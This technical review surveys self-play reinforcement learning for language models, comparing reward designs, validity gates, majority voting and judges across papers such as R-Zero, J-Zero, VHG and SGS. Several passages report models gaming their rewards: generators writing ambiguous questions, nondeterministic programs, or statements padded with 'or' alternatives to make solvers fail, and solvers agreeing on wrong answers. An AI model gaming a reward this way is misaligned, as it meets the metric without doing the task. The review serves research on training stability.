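Passages did not help every model. Removing them lowered the average maths score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 51.2 to 46.2, but raised that of the 0.6-billion-parameter model from 22.6 to 23.8. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smallest models could not understand the text well enough to write correct answers from it. The 1.2-point gain could also be due to chance.

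The most informative experiment removed the generator's answers. With no reference answer to compare against, the researchers gave each of the solver's rollouts a random reward of 1 or 0, with equal probability. In a milder version, rollouts without a properly formatted answer always got 0. The random rewards also made the generator's difficulty reward meaningless. All scores are Qwen3-1.7B's averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

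| Solver's reward | Maths score |
|---|---|
| Format training only, no reinforcement learning | 24.6 |
| Random | 0.8 |
| Random, but 0 for bad format | 32.2 |
| Agreement with the generator's answer | 38.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the solver benefits substantially from the generator's answers, and the drop from 38.3 to 32.2 supports this. But the version with random marks and a format check still gained 7.6 points over the starting score, more than half of PasoDoble's full gain of 13.6. Correct references cannot explain those points, because the marks were random. Chen and colleagues' format-only control gave a similar result on linear equations. A rise in benchmark scores is therefore poor evidence that a system's references are accurate.

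### Answers chosen by majority vote

R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct, because it has no documents and no answer from the generator. Huang and colleagues train the generator while the solver's weights stay fixed, then have it write 8,000 questions. A question enters the training set if between three and seven of the solver's ten answers match the most common one. The solver then trains on those questions, and the next round begins.

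The solve rate in this system measures how consistent the solver is. If the solver makes the same mistake in all ten attempts, its solve rate is 100%. Suppose the solver answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. The wrong answer will win the vote more often than not, and training will then make the mistake more common. The generator will also earn close to its maximum reward, because about half the answers agree. An ambiguous question can earn the same reward if the solver's answers are split between two readings of it.

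Voting works when the solver's mistakes are scattered. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and no wrong answer exceeds 10%, the right answer nearly always wins. Huang and colleagues measured the benefit on 200 questions from the first round. The untrained model's answers agreed with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 48% of the time, while the majority answers agreed 79% of the time.

This advantage shrank as training continued. Huang and colleagues checked the majority answers for Qwen3-4B-Base against GPT-4o and, separately, against Google's Gemini. They also ran a version in which a single model played both roles.

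| Round | Correct references, by GPT-4o | Correct references, by Gemini | Maths score | Correct references, one shared model | Maths score, one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

By round 3 the two checks differ by 14 points, so neither gives an exact figure. They used different samples, and each assumes that a fallible model's answers are correct. Both still show a steep fall in the vote's accuracy. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to harder questions, on which the vote is less reliable. The round 1 solver agreed with GPT-4o on 59% of the first round's questions and 47% of the third's, which fits that explanation. But more ambiguous questions would also lower agreement, since two models that read a question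 differently will give different answers.

The reference answers were worse in every round with one shared model than with separate models. The researchers suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. The shared model's maths score fell from round 2 onward, while the separate models kept improving until round 3.

The evidence that wrong references cause the later decline is mixed. Huang and colleagues ran the same test on smaller models and found similar reference accuracy in each round, falling from about 70% in round 1 to 44–45% in round 4. But the 0.6-billion-parameter model got worse after round 1, when 70.6% of its references were still right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in round 3 with 48.8%, so no single level of accuracy marks the point where training starts to do harm. The researchers suggest that training only on text from models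 like itself may also harm the solver, because it can reduce variety and reinforce the solver's biases.

It is less clear how the larger model improved when half its references were wrong. The correct references may push the solver in a consistent direction while the wrong ones partly cancel each other out. Some of the gain may also have had little to do with the references, as in PasoDoble's experiment with random marks, but Huang and colleagues did not run that control.

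Majority voting also worked for Chen and colleagues on three-digit multiplication, but their model started at 79% accuracy, where the most common answer is usually correct. Their result does not show that voting would work on problems the solver usually gets wrong, which are the problems a difficulty reward leads the generator to produce.

### Tasks with no correct answer

Requests for advice, stories or explanations have better and worse responses but no reference answer to compare them with. The usual substitute is a judge, a model that scores each response. A common type is a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. In *Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) used a reward model to find prompts on which the solver's best and worst responses scored far apart, then wrote new prompts based on those.

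When a judge scores the solver's responses, measured error may reflect a bad response, a judge that fails to recognise a good one, or a task that allows no good response. A solver can also raise its score by learning to produce features that the judge scores highly, such as long answers or neat formatting.

#### Comparing responses with and without a hint

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, try to do without a judge. (The lead author, Chengsong Huang, also led R-Zero.) Their generator writes a request and a short hint for answering it. The solver first answers without the hint, producing a response $a$ made up of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$. The system then measures how much less likely the solver would have been to write that same response if it had seen the hint:

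$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the solver assigns to a token, $q$ is the request, $h$ is the hint and $a_{<t}$ is the response so far. A $\delta$ of 0.05, typical of the pairs that G-Zero trains on, means that the hint makes each token about 5% less likely on average. If the request is easy or the hint is useless, the hint should change little and $\delta$ should be near zero. Huang and colleagues therefore expect a high $\delta$ only when the request is hard and the hint supplies something the solver lacked.

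The generator's reward is $\delta$ minus a length penalty and a repetition penalty. Hints longer than 200 characters lose 0.03 for every extra 100 characters, since a long hint could shift the solver's probabilities just by adding text. The repetition penalty works as it does in R-Zero. A missing or badly formatted request or hint receives −1, minus the repetition penalty. These deductions are large compared with a typical $\delta$. For example, each member of a group that fills a tenth of the batch loses 0.1.

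The solver then learns to prefer the response it wrote with the hint over the one it wrote without the hint. It trains only on pairs in the lower half of $\delta$ values. Huang and colleagues suspect that the highest values often come from hints that give away the answer. The average score was 35.0 when training on the lower half, 34.7 on all pairs and 34.0 on the upper half, so the evidence for their suspicion is slight.

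Nothing in the method verifies that a hint improves the response. A confident but false hint would also change the solver's response, and the solver would then learn to prefer the worse version. The paper proves that an idealised form of the method approaches the best possible solver, but the guarantee weakens as more pairs have the worse response marked as preferred. In the second round, $\delta$ rose even though the solver had improved. The researchers take this as a sign that the hints became more informative, but $\delta$ would also rise if they became more misleading.

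Two rounds of G-Zero produced small gains. The average score over seven measures of conversation, instruction following and competition mathematics rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. R-Zero lowered these averages to 32.6 and 40.9, although it did better than G-Zero in mathematics on the Qwen model.

#### Training the judge along with the solver

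Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, keep the judge but train it too. They argue that a fixed judge limits the solver, because once it can no longer tell the solver's better responses from its worse ones, its scores have nothing more to teach. In J-Zero the judge scores each response between 0 and 1. If $\bar r$ is the average score of the solver's responses to a task, the generator earns

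$$\max(0,\ 1 - \bar r - \text{repetition penalty}),$$

with the same kind of repetition penalty as R-Zero. A badly formatted task earns −1 minus the penalty.

This reward is raw error with a judge's score in place of the solve rate. It has no penalty for tasks on which every response scores near zero, so the generator can still earn a high reward by producing impossible tasks. The solver is partly protected because it trains on the tasks where its scores vary most, and scores that are always near zero vary little.

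The judge is trained on pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. Using the judge's own scores to choose the better response would reinforce its mistakes, so Chu and colleagues build the pairs in two other ways. First, they pair the solver's answer to a task with the generator's and assume the solver's is better, since only the solver trains on answering. Second, they have the generator split a task into parts, the solver answer each part, and the generator combine the results. They assume this combined response is better than the solver's response to the whole task at once.

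The researchers tested both assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, which response it preferred. It chose the solver's response over the generator's 87.9% of the time in the first round, but this rate later fell to about 66%. It chose the combined response only 21.1% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth round. After that, the rate rose to between 70% and 80%.

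The judge trains on both kinds of pair from the start, although Chu and colleagues describe them as complementary, with one reliable early and the other late. If the two kinds were equally common, Claude agreed with the order of only about 55% of the first round's pairs. A judge with no prior training would have learned little from them, but J-Zero's judge was an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model that could already distinguish good responses from bad.

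That reward model accounts for much of J-Zero's advantage. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base. "Checkable" covers eleven benchmarks in mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following, and "open-ended" covers three benchmarks of conversation and creative writing.

| Training | Checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
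| J-Zero, judge fixed | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

With a fixed judge, J-Zero beat R-Zero by 3.1 points on checkable tasks and 3.7 on open-ended ones. Training the judge added 1.7 and 4.4 points, respectively. R-Zero has no outside model to learn from, so J-Zero's lead partly reflects the value of a good reward model. Training the judge made more difference to how long the system kept improving. The version with a fixed judge matched the full system for three rounds and then levelled off, while the full system was still improving after ten. R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two rounds.

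On Qwen3-8B-Base, J-Zero scored 58.6 on checkable tasks and 23.4 on open-ended ones, compared with 55.0 and 15.5 for R-Zero. Language models grade the responses on the open-ended benchmarks, so a solver trained on one model's judgments may score higher partly because another model grades similarly. That cannot explain the gains in mathematics, where the benchmarks have fixed answers.

The G-Zero and J-Zero experiments also gave opposite results for R-Zero. One measure of instruction following counts the prompts on which a response meets every stated requirement. Training Qwen3-8B-Base with R-Zero lowered this score from 43.1 to 37.6 in the G-Zero experiments but raised it from 46.4 to 50.5 in the J-Zero experiments. The G-Zero experiments trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which may explain the difference. This discrepancy leaves it unclear whether comparing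 hinted responses works better than majority voting outside mathematics.

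## Keeping invalid problems out of training

An invalid problem can earn the generator a reward because it can make the solver fail. The program may crash, the question may have two defensible answers, or the reference answer may be wrong. A system can use a gate, a penalty, or both. A gate admits or rejects each problem before the solver trains on it. A penalty lowers the generator's reward for an invalid problem but does not change the solver's training data.

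A penalty alone lets the solver train on invalid problems until the generator learns to stop writing them. A gate keeps those problems out of the solver's training data, but without a penalty, the generator may still earn reward for them. Absolute Zero uses both, so its results can't show which one keeps training stable.

### Switching the gate off

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in a simplified version of Absolute Zero. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, played both roles on a single type of problem. The generator wrote a Python function and an input, and the solver predicted the printed output. The gate ran each program twice and admitted it only if both runs succeeded and gave the same output. With the gate off, any response the system could read as a problem entered the training pool.

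The researchers also varied what each role's reward depended on. The solver earned reward either for matching Python's output or for agreement among its 16 rollouts on a problem. In the agreement version, each rollout's reward was the share of those 16 that gave the same answer, whether or not the answer was right. The generator always earned raw error, $1-s$, where $s$ is the solve rate on eight further rollouts. The researchers graded those eight against either Python's output or the output the generator had claimed.

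To rule out quirks of Python, Pu and colleagues built a second version of the task in an invented language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(ADD(x, y), NEG(x)) equals 3 when x is 2 and y is 1. Every valid expression has exactly one value, and the model could not have seen the language before. This version accepts an expression only if it has a value at all 25 points of a small grid, which removes many expressions that divide by zero.

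| Gate | Generator's error measured against | Solver's reward | Python accuracy | Twin accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | true output | true output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | true output | agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | generator's claim | agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | true output | true output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | generator's claim | true output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
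| Off | true output | agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | generator's claim | agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, Python accuracy rose to almost five times its starting value, even when neither the generator's nor the solver's reward used a true output. Without it, all four Python solvers ended with accuracy near zero. Their accuracy also collapsed on two tasks they weren't trained on: predicting a program's input and writing code. The paper reports only one result per setting, but the difference between 0.67 and 0.007 is far too large to be chance.

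### Two routes to collapse

When the solver's reward is agreement among its rollouts, a common wrong answer scores higher than a rarer right one. If 11 of 16 rollouts give the same wrong answer and five give the right one, each wrong rollout gets a reward of 0.69 and each right rollout gets 0.31. GRPO then makes the wrong answer more likely. Once all 16 rollouts give the wrong answer, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so the reward provides no signal to correct the error.

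Pu and colleagues tracked this by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. Without the gate, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning that agreement was near-perfect but almost all the answers were wrong. When the gate was on and the generator's error was measured against its own claims, the gap stayed near zero.

The gate probably helps because a sound program has a right answer for the rollouts to agree on. Accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.67 under the agreement reward, so on sound programs agreement must usually have favoured the right answer. A program that crashes has no right answer, so rollouts can agree on it only through a shared habit. The gate does not stop a solver from earning full marks for agreement by answering "0" to every problem. Training did not find such a solution in the experiments, which ran for at most 700 steps, but it might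 in a longer run.

Solvers marked against true outputs collapsed for a different reason. Without the gate, the generator wrote programs whose output depends on rounding, side effects or the order in which Python stores items. For example, a program that prints a set of words can list them in a different order on each run, so a solver may predict a valid order and still be marked wrong.

Pu and colleagues argue that such programs make the reward uninformative. That can't fully explain why the solver's accuracy fell from 0.14 to 0.002, because an uninformative reward should leave accuracy near where it started. The fall suggests that training favoured some kind of wrong answer, which the paper does not identify. Alternatively, training the generator to write broken programs may have damaged the solver too, since the two roles share weights.

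### Why true answers for the generator made things worse

When the solver's reward was agreement and the gate was off, the Python solver collapsed in fewer steps if the generator's error was measured against true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, since one might expect access to true outputs to slow the collapse. They explain that a generator with this access writes cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver's rollouts agree more easily. The solver therefore sooner reaches the point where it agrees with itself regardless of the truth.

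The generator's reward formula is a second possible explanation, which the paper does not test. A generator rewarded for the solver's errors, measured against true outputs, gets the highest reward for programs that the solver always gets wrong, including those on which every rollout gives the same wrong answer. It would therefore learn to generate more programs on which the solver's reward reinforces mistakes.

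The evidence for the paradox is a difference in speed on the Python task, where both solvers ended near zero. The twin task does not clearly support it, since the solver paired with a generator that used true outputs finished at 0.38 and the other solver finished at 0.18.

### How much leakage training can stand

Few gates are perfect, so Pu and colleagues tested what happens when each program that fails the gate is still admitted with probability $\varepsilon$. They used the setting where neither role's reward depended on true outputs. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the agreement reward exceeded true accuracy on the training problems by 0.16. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this gap grew to 0.44, but accuracy on separate output-prediction problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. That accuracy was still 0.651 at $\varepsilon = 0.20$, but fell to 0.004 at $\varepsilon = 0.40$.

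The widening gap could be an early warning, but computing it requires true answers, so a system that relies on voting, such as R-Zero, would need an outside check to measure it.

A broad benchmark average could also hide the collapse. Pu and colleagues tracked a second score that mixed in easier and less closely related problems. At $\varepsilon = 0.40$, this mixed score was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, although accuracy on the task the solver was training for had fallen almost to zero. With no leak, the mixed score was 0.619.

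The thresholds of 5%, 20% and 40% do not transfer directly to other systems, because $\varepsilon$ is the chance of admitting a failed program and not the share of bad programs in the pool. If a share $v$ of the generator's programs is valid, the share of bad programs among those admitted is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-v)}{v + \varepsilon(1-v)}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is about 5% if half the programs are valid but 31% if only a tenth are, so the same $\varepsilon$ does more harm when the generator produces fewer valid programs.

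A strict gate can also leave the solver short of new problems. Late in the run with no leak, fewer than 1% of the generator's proposals entered the training pool, though Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of the problems rather than to the gate. Relaxing the gate to admit more problems eventually lowered the solver's accuracy, even though the solver was already stable. They trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then switched to $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The solver kept pace with the strict run until step 400, but by step 450 its accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. At step 500 the figures were 0.481 and 0.686.

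This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier one, in which the same 5% leak, present from the first step, lowered the score by less than a point. Opening the gate late may be more harmful than leaving it slightly open throughout, or results at this leak rate may vary widely between runs. One run of each kind isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Neither result suggests any benefit from a looser gate.

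### Whether the gate matters more than the reward

Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate, not the reward, determines whether self-play stays stable. The Python results fit this claim, but the twin task fits it less well, because with its gate off, whether the solver collapsed depended on its reward. Solvers marked against true outputs finished at 0.50 and 0.58, close to the untrained model's 0.53, while solvers rewarded for agreement fell to 0.38 and 0.18.

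The researchers answer that the twin's interpreter serves the same purpose as the gate, since it can't produce an ambiguous output. But if that were the full explanation, the solvers rewarded for agreement should have survived too. The results make more sense if programs with no output and programs with ambiguous outputs harm training in different ways. If an expression has no value, no answer can match it, so every rollout marked against the truth fails and GRPO makes no update. Under an agreement reward, the rollouts can still agree on an answer, and the solver will learn it. Marking against true outputs therefore protects the solver from expressions with no value, but not from Python programs whose output changes between runs.

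The twin task also gives little evidence that the gate helps a solver learn when its answers are graded against true outputs. Accuracy was 0.61 with the gate and 0.58 without it. Each figure comes from 150 test problems and has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the difference is not statistically significant.

Pu and colleagues say that no reward they tested was sufficient without the gate, but they tested a narrow range of rewards. The generator's reward was raw error in every run, the formula most likely to encourage broken programs. No run penalized invalid programs or used Absolute Zero's rule of giving no reward when every rollout fails. They also did not test the gate with a solver scored against true outputs and a generator scored against its own claims. Every run used the same 4-billion-parameter model. A stronger generator might write fewer broken programs without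 a gate, or it might find ambiguous programs that give the same output on two runs and a different one on the third.

The results justify a strict gate for Python problems, since under both solver rewards training succeeded with the gate and collapsed without it. They don't rule out that a better generator reward could achieve much of the same effect.

### Paying the generator only for verified problems

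Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, put validity into the generator's reward as well as using it as a gate. In their system, VHG, the generator writes a problem $x$ with a reference answer $y$, and a separate verifier accepts or rejects the pair. The generator earns

$$r = V(x, y)\,(1 - s),$$

where $V$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the pair and 0 if it rejects it. The solver trains only on accepted pairs.

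The cleanest test uses indefinite integrals, because differentiating a function is mechanical while integrating one can be very hard. The generator can start from $\sqrt{x}\,(e^x - 1)$, differentiate it, and ask the solver to integrate the result:

$$\int \frac{e^x(2x+1) - 1}{2\sqrt{x}}\,dx.$$

SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, differentiates the generator's answer and checks that the result equals the function in the question. Of the 4,076 problems it accepted, only two failed a later test.

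Other systems give the generator no reward for a problem the solver never solves ($s = 0$), because the problem may be invalid. VHG can give the full reward of 1 because SymPy has confirmed that a correct answer exists. The solver still learns nothing from such a problem, so Lai and colleagues train it only on problems with solve rates between 10% and 90%. They archive the harder ones and test them again when the solver has improved.

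The generator learned to write valid problems before it learned to write hard ones. In the first 50 steps, the share of its problems with correct reference answers rose from 30.6% to 65.2%, and the solver's solve rate on valid problems rose slightly. Over the next 150 steps, that solve rate fell from 42.0% to 17.6%, while the share with correct reference answers ended at 75.5%. Rewarding only verified problems therefore improved the generator's problems.

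Few subjects allow such an exact check, but formal verification provides one for some code. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), the generator writes a mathematical description of the permitted inputs and the required behaviour, and a formal verifier checks the solver's program against it. Grading therefore does not depend on a handful of tests, but every solver would still fail if no program could satisfy the description.

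Lai and colleagues used language models as verifiers for general mathematics. DeepSeek V3.2 judged problems during the generator's training, and GPT-5.4 checked the problems that went on to the solver. Both are much stronger than the 4-billion-parameter model being trained. The table compares VHG's first round with three alternatives, all starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. The R-Zero figures come from its best round overall.

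| Training | Integration, competition | Integration, qualifier | Integration, stress test | General maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 52.5 | 43.3 | 56.8 |
| R-Zero | 30.7 | 62.8 | 52.9 | 66.2 |
| GRPO on existing problems | 38.8 | 66.5 | 60.3 | 67.6 |
| GRPO with added starter examples | 43.0 | 66.4 | 57.5 | 67.5 |
| VHG | 45.4 | 69.4 | 64.7 | 69.0 |

R-Zero did worse than ordinary training on existing problems in every column, and VHG did better. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to verification, but they compared whole systems and did no run that removed only the verifier, so its contribution is unknown. Besides a verifier, VHG had human-written problems to build on, and its generator first trained on examples from a stronger model. The row with added starter examples shows that giving those examples to the solver does not explain the gains.

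For a developer, the most relevant comparison is with GRPO on existing problems, which are already available. Averaged over all test problems, VHG scored 4.3 points higher on integration (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.8) and 1.4 points higher on general mathematics (0.9 to 1.9). These intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for differences between training runs. When CompassPlay repeated Absolute Zero's training, mathematics scores varied by about a point between runs, so VHG's lead on general mathematics could be due to chance. Two further rounds on integration added 2.9 points and then 0.8.

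A verifier can also accept a valid problem that has become easier. One of VHG's published challenge problems starts from a triangle question with two given relations and adds that two sides are in the ratio 13 to 15. The original relations already imply this ratio, and the ratio alone gives the answer, −1/14, by the law of tangents.

### Checking that a question can be answered

Questions for a search engine need a different test. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains one model both to write and to answer questions that require several searches. The generator receives an answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it, and writes a question that should lead to it. The solver then searches for the answer. The generator's reward is the solver's raw error rate, so it could earn a high reward by writing questions that have nothing to do with the answer it was given.

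The system first uses simple rules to reject questions that are very short or contain the answer. A model then tries to answer each remaining question from the documents the generator found, without searching. If it fails, the system discards the question. A question that passes can be answered with the right documents, so if the solver fails, it should be because it did not find them.

The generator could still exploit this check. Given the answer "Otis Williams", it wrote the question "Temptations singer". Its documents featured Williams, a founder of the group, but the Temptations have had many singers. On one attempt the solver answered "David Ruffin", another of them, and was marked wrong. Similarly, a generator that has read five biographies could ask who was born earliest, which has a clear answer only among those five people.

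Lu and colleagues responded by adding unrelated documents to the check. Extra biographies would reveal the flaw in the question about the earliest birth, but probably not the one in "Temptations singer", since a random document is unlikely to mention another member of the group. The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three benchmarks of simpler questions and four that require combining several facts.

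| Answerability check | Simpler questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check, no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check, 1 unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Check, 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check, 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Removing Pu and colleagues' gate made their solver collapse. Removing this check left the solver almost where it started, so nearly all of the benefit of self-play depended on the check. The 9-point gain on simpler questions is convincing. The best number of unrelated documents is much less certain, because the scores on multi-step questions rise and fall irregularly and have a sampling error of about 1.5 points.

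The check also uses an outside model, which by default has 32 billion parameters and is much larger than the model in training. The 50,000 starting answers come from public training sets, including those of two of the seven benchmarks. The method therefore uses human-selected answers, though it needs no human-written questions.

### What to do about rejected problems

Rejecting invalid questions leaves gaps in the training batch, and how those gaps are filled matters. Early in training, almost none of the generator's questions passed Lu and colleagues' check, though the rate later rose to about 50%. They compared four ways to fill the gaps, each starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which scored 22.3 on average before training.

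| What replaces a rejected question | Average score |
|---|---|
| A dummy question with nothing to learn | 41.4 |
| New questions, generated until the batch is full | 42.4 |
| Any earlier valid question | 44.4 |
| An earlier valid question, from a store emptied every 10 steps | 48.7 |

The best method of filling batches beat the worst by 7.3 points. Reusing questions did better than generating new ones, perhaps because the solver could learn more from a second attempt at the same question. Lu and colleagues argue that unlimited reuse made the solver overfit to old questions, and that emptying the question store prevented this. Comparing gates can therefore be misleading if the systems fill their batches differently.

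In these runs, the generator received a reward of zero for each rejected question. When the researchers changed this reward to −0.1, the generator's questions became more random and the share that passed the check fell towards zero. The solver kept training on the same small stock of old questions, and its training reward kept rising because it was memorizing them.

The update rule probably explains why such a small penalty did so much harm. Lu and colleagues trained the generator with REINFORCE, which multiplies each update by the raw reward without subtracting an average. A reward of zero changes nothing, while a negative reward makes the sampled question less likely without making any particular alternative more likely. If 5 of 100 questions pass and receive 0.5 each, while the other 95 are penalized 0.1 each, the rewards total 2.5 and the penalties 9.5, so most of the training pushes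 the generator away from its current questions.

Absolute Zero's penalty of −1 is ten times larger and caused no such failure. Absolute Zero subtracts the average reward for each role and task type from each reward, so if every proposal earned −1, none would produce an update. With this subtraction, training discourages invalid problems even if they earn zero, as long as valid ones earn more.

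## Valid problems that teach nothing

A problem can be valid and hard and still teach the solver nothing worth learning. A problem is valid if it is well-posed and its marking is correct, hard if the solver often fails it, and useful if training on it helps the solver with the problems that the researchers care about. Variety is a property of a set of problems rather than of one problem. Each of these properties can be present while another is missing.

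| Present | Missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Difficulty | "What is 2 + 3?", for a solver that never gets it wrong |
| Difficulty | Usefulness | multiplying two 30-digit numbers, for a solver that should be learning geometry |
| Usefulness | Variety | a good question about chickens and rabbits, repeated a thousand times with other animals |
| Variety | Validity | a hundred questions on a hundred topics, each with a wrong reference answer |

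A solve rate measures only difficulty. Formal proof is a good setting for testing whether that is enough, because the solver can never prove a false statement. A false statement therefore always has a solve rate of $s = 0$, and a generator that is not rewarded at $s = 0$ gets no reward for it.

### Adding a quality score

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of 3,323 fixed target problems in Lean 4 a model could eventually prove. The targets came from a larger collection of mathematics problems that software had translated into Lean. The researchers removed statements that existing provers proved easily, statements whose negation a prover could prove, and statements that GPT-5 mini classified as impossible. A few impossible statements may remain, so the highest achievable score could be below 100%.

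The Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) method has a solver, a generator and a third role called the Guide. All three start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs. The solver and generator then train separately, while the Guide's weights stay fixed.

In each round, the solver attempts every target eight times. For each target it has never proved, the generator writes one related statement that should be easier, and the solver attempts that statement eight times too. The solver then trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems it solved in at most half of its attempts.

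The generator's reward is a difficulty score multiplied by a quality score, $r = D \times Q$. The difficulty score is

$$D = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s \text{ is in the top 30\% of the batch,} \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The Guide supplies three numbers for the quality score. Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and rates how much the statement would help to prove its target. Complexity runs from 0 to 4 and rates how tangled the conclusion is. Redundancy is 1 if the statement has premises that its proof doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, then $Q = 0$. Otherwise

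$$Q = \max\bigl(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\bigr).$$

A statement with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundant premises has $Q = 6$. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, $D = 0.75$ and the reward is 4.5. If the generator pads the same conclusion with unrelated alternatives until its complexity reaches 3, the reward falls to zero, no matter how hard the statement has become. Before the update, the system rescales the rewards in each batch to range from 0 to 1.

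### What happened without the Guide

Bailey and colleagues wanted to see how self-play behaves with large amounts of computation, so they ran SGS for more than 200 rounds, longer than earlier experiments. They say that they saw the generator's problems get worse only because the runs were so long. They also estimated where each method would level off, by fitting an S-shaped curve to the share of targets proved at least once:

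$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of outputs sampled so far, $R_0$ is the share proved at the start, $A$ is the fitted limit, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the value of $C$ at which half of the eventual gain is reached, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

| Version | Generator sees the targets | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the targets alone | no generator | no | baseline |
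| Difficulty reward only | no | no | no better than the baseline |
| SGS without the Guide | yes | no | fitted limit 65.5% |
| Full SGS | yes | yes | fitted limit 67.1%, 7% above the baseline |

The run in the second row comes closest to rewarding difficulty alone. The generator received a fixed prompt to write an interesting Lean theorem, and its reward depended only on the solve rate. It wrote many statements that the solver found hard but could sometimes prove, yet training on them did not help the solver prove more targets. The statements might still have improved the solver on other mathematics, which this experiment did not measure.

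Showing the generator the targets helped a great deal, but its problems still deteriorated. From about 4 million sampled outputs, the version without the Guide wrote far more statements suitable for training, but the share with an "or" in the conclusion rose above 80%, compared with under 10% in the target set. The average conclusion also grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

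Adding alternatives to a statement is probably an easy way for the generator to make the solver fail. A proof of "A or B" needs only a proof of A or a proof of B. Suppose the solver can always prove A, and the generator adds three false alternatives. The statement is still provable, but the solver now has to pick the right part. If it picked at random, its solve rate would fall from 100% to 25% and the difficulty score would rise from 0 to 0.75, even though the solver would have no new mathematics to learn.

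One target was about the sides of a triangle, and proving it required splitting into cases by which side was longest. By round 195, full SGS had produced a variant that assumed an order for the sides, which is one of those cases. SGS without the Guide produced a convoluted string of alternatives from the same target.

### How much the Guide added

The Guide clearly changed what the generator wrote, but whether it helped the solver prove more targets is less certain. The fitted limits with and without the Guide differ by 1.6 points, or about 53 of the 3,323 targets. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main run's curve to 100 random halves of its data, the limit had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. If the fit without the Guide is equally uncertain, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the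 difference itself. The refits also don't account for chance differences between training runs.

Full SGS was ahead at every point in training, which is more reassuring than the fitted limits. But the score is cumulative, so an early lead gained by luck tends to last. The lead also predated the generator's collapse into long strings of alternatives, so the collapse can't account for all of it. Most of the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning remained without the Guide, so it must have come from showing the generator the targets. With or without the Guide, SGS also beat a run with a frozen generator.

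Two of the other headline comparisons are weaker than they look. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover, but it had trained on those targets throughout and made about 1,600 attempts at each. The larger model had four attempts at each target and no training on them. SGS also proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 targets that the reinforcement-learning run never proved. However, testing only on problems that one run failed to solve favours any other run, and SGS sampled twice as many outputs.

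Bailey and colleagues found another sign that the generated statements were useful. In the period before the solver first proved a target, a growing share of the statements written for that target were suitable for training. This would happen if training on the statements helped the solver prove the target, but also if the solver were getting better at that kind of mathematics for other reasons, which would bring both the statements and the target within reach.

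### When the solver stops varying its answers

A change in the solver can also remove the generator's training signal. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few answers, which researchers measure as a fall in entropy. As entropy falls, eight attempts at the same problem become nearly identical.

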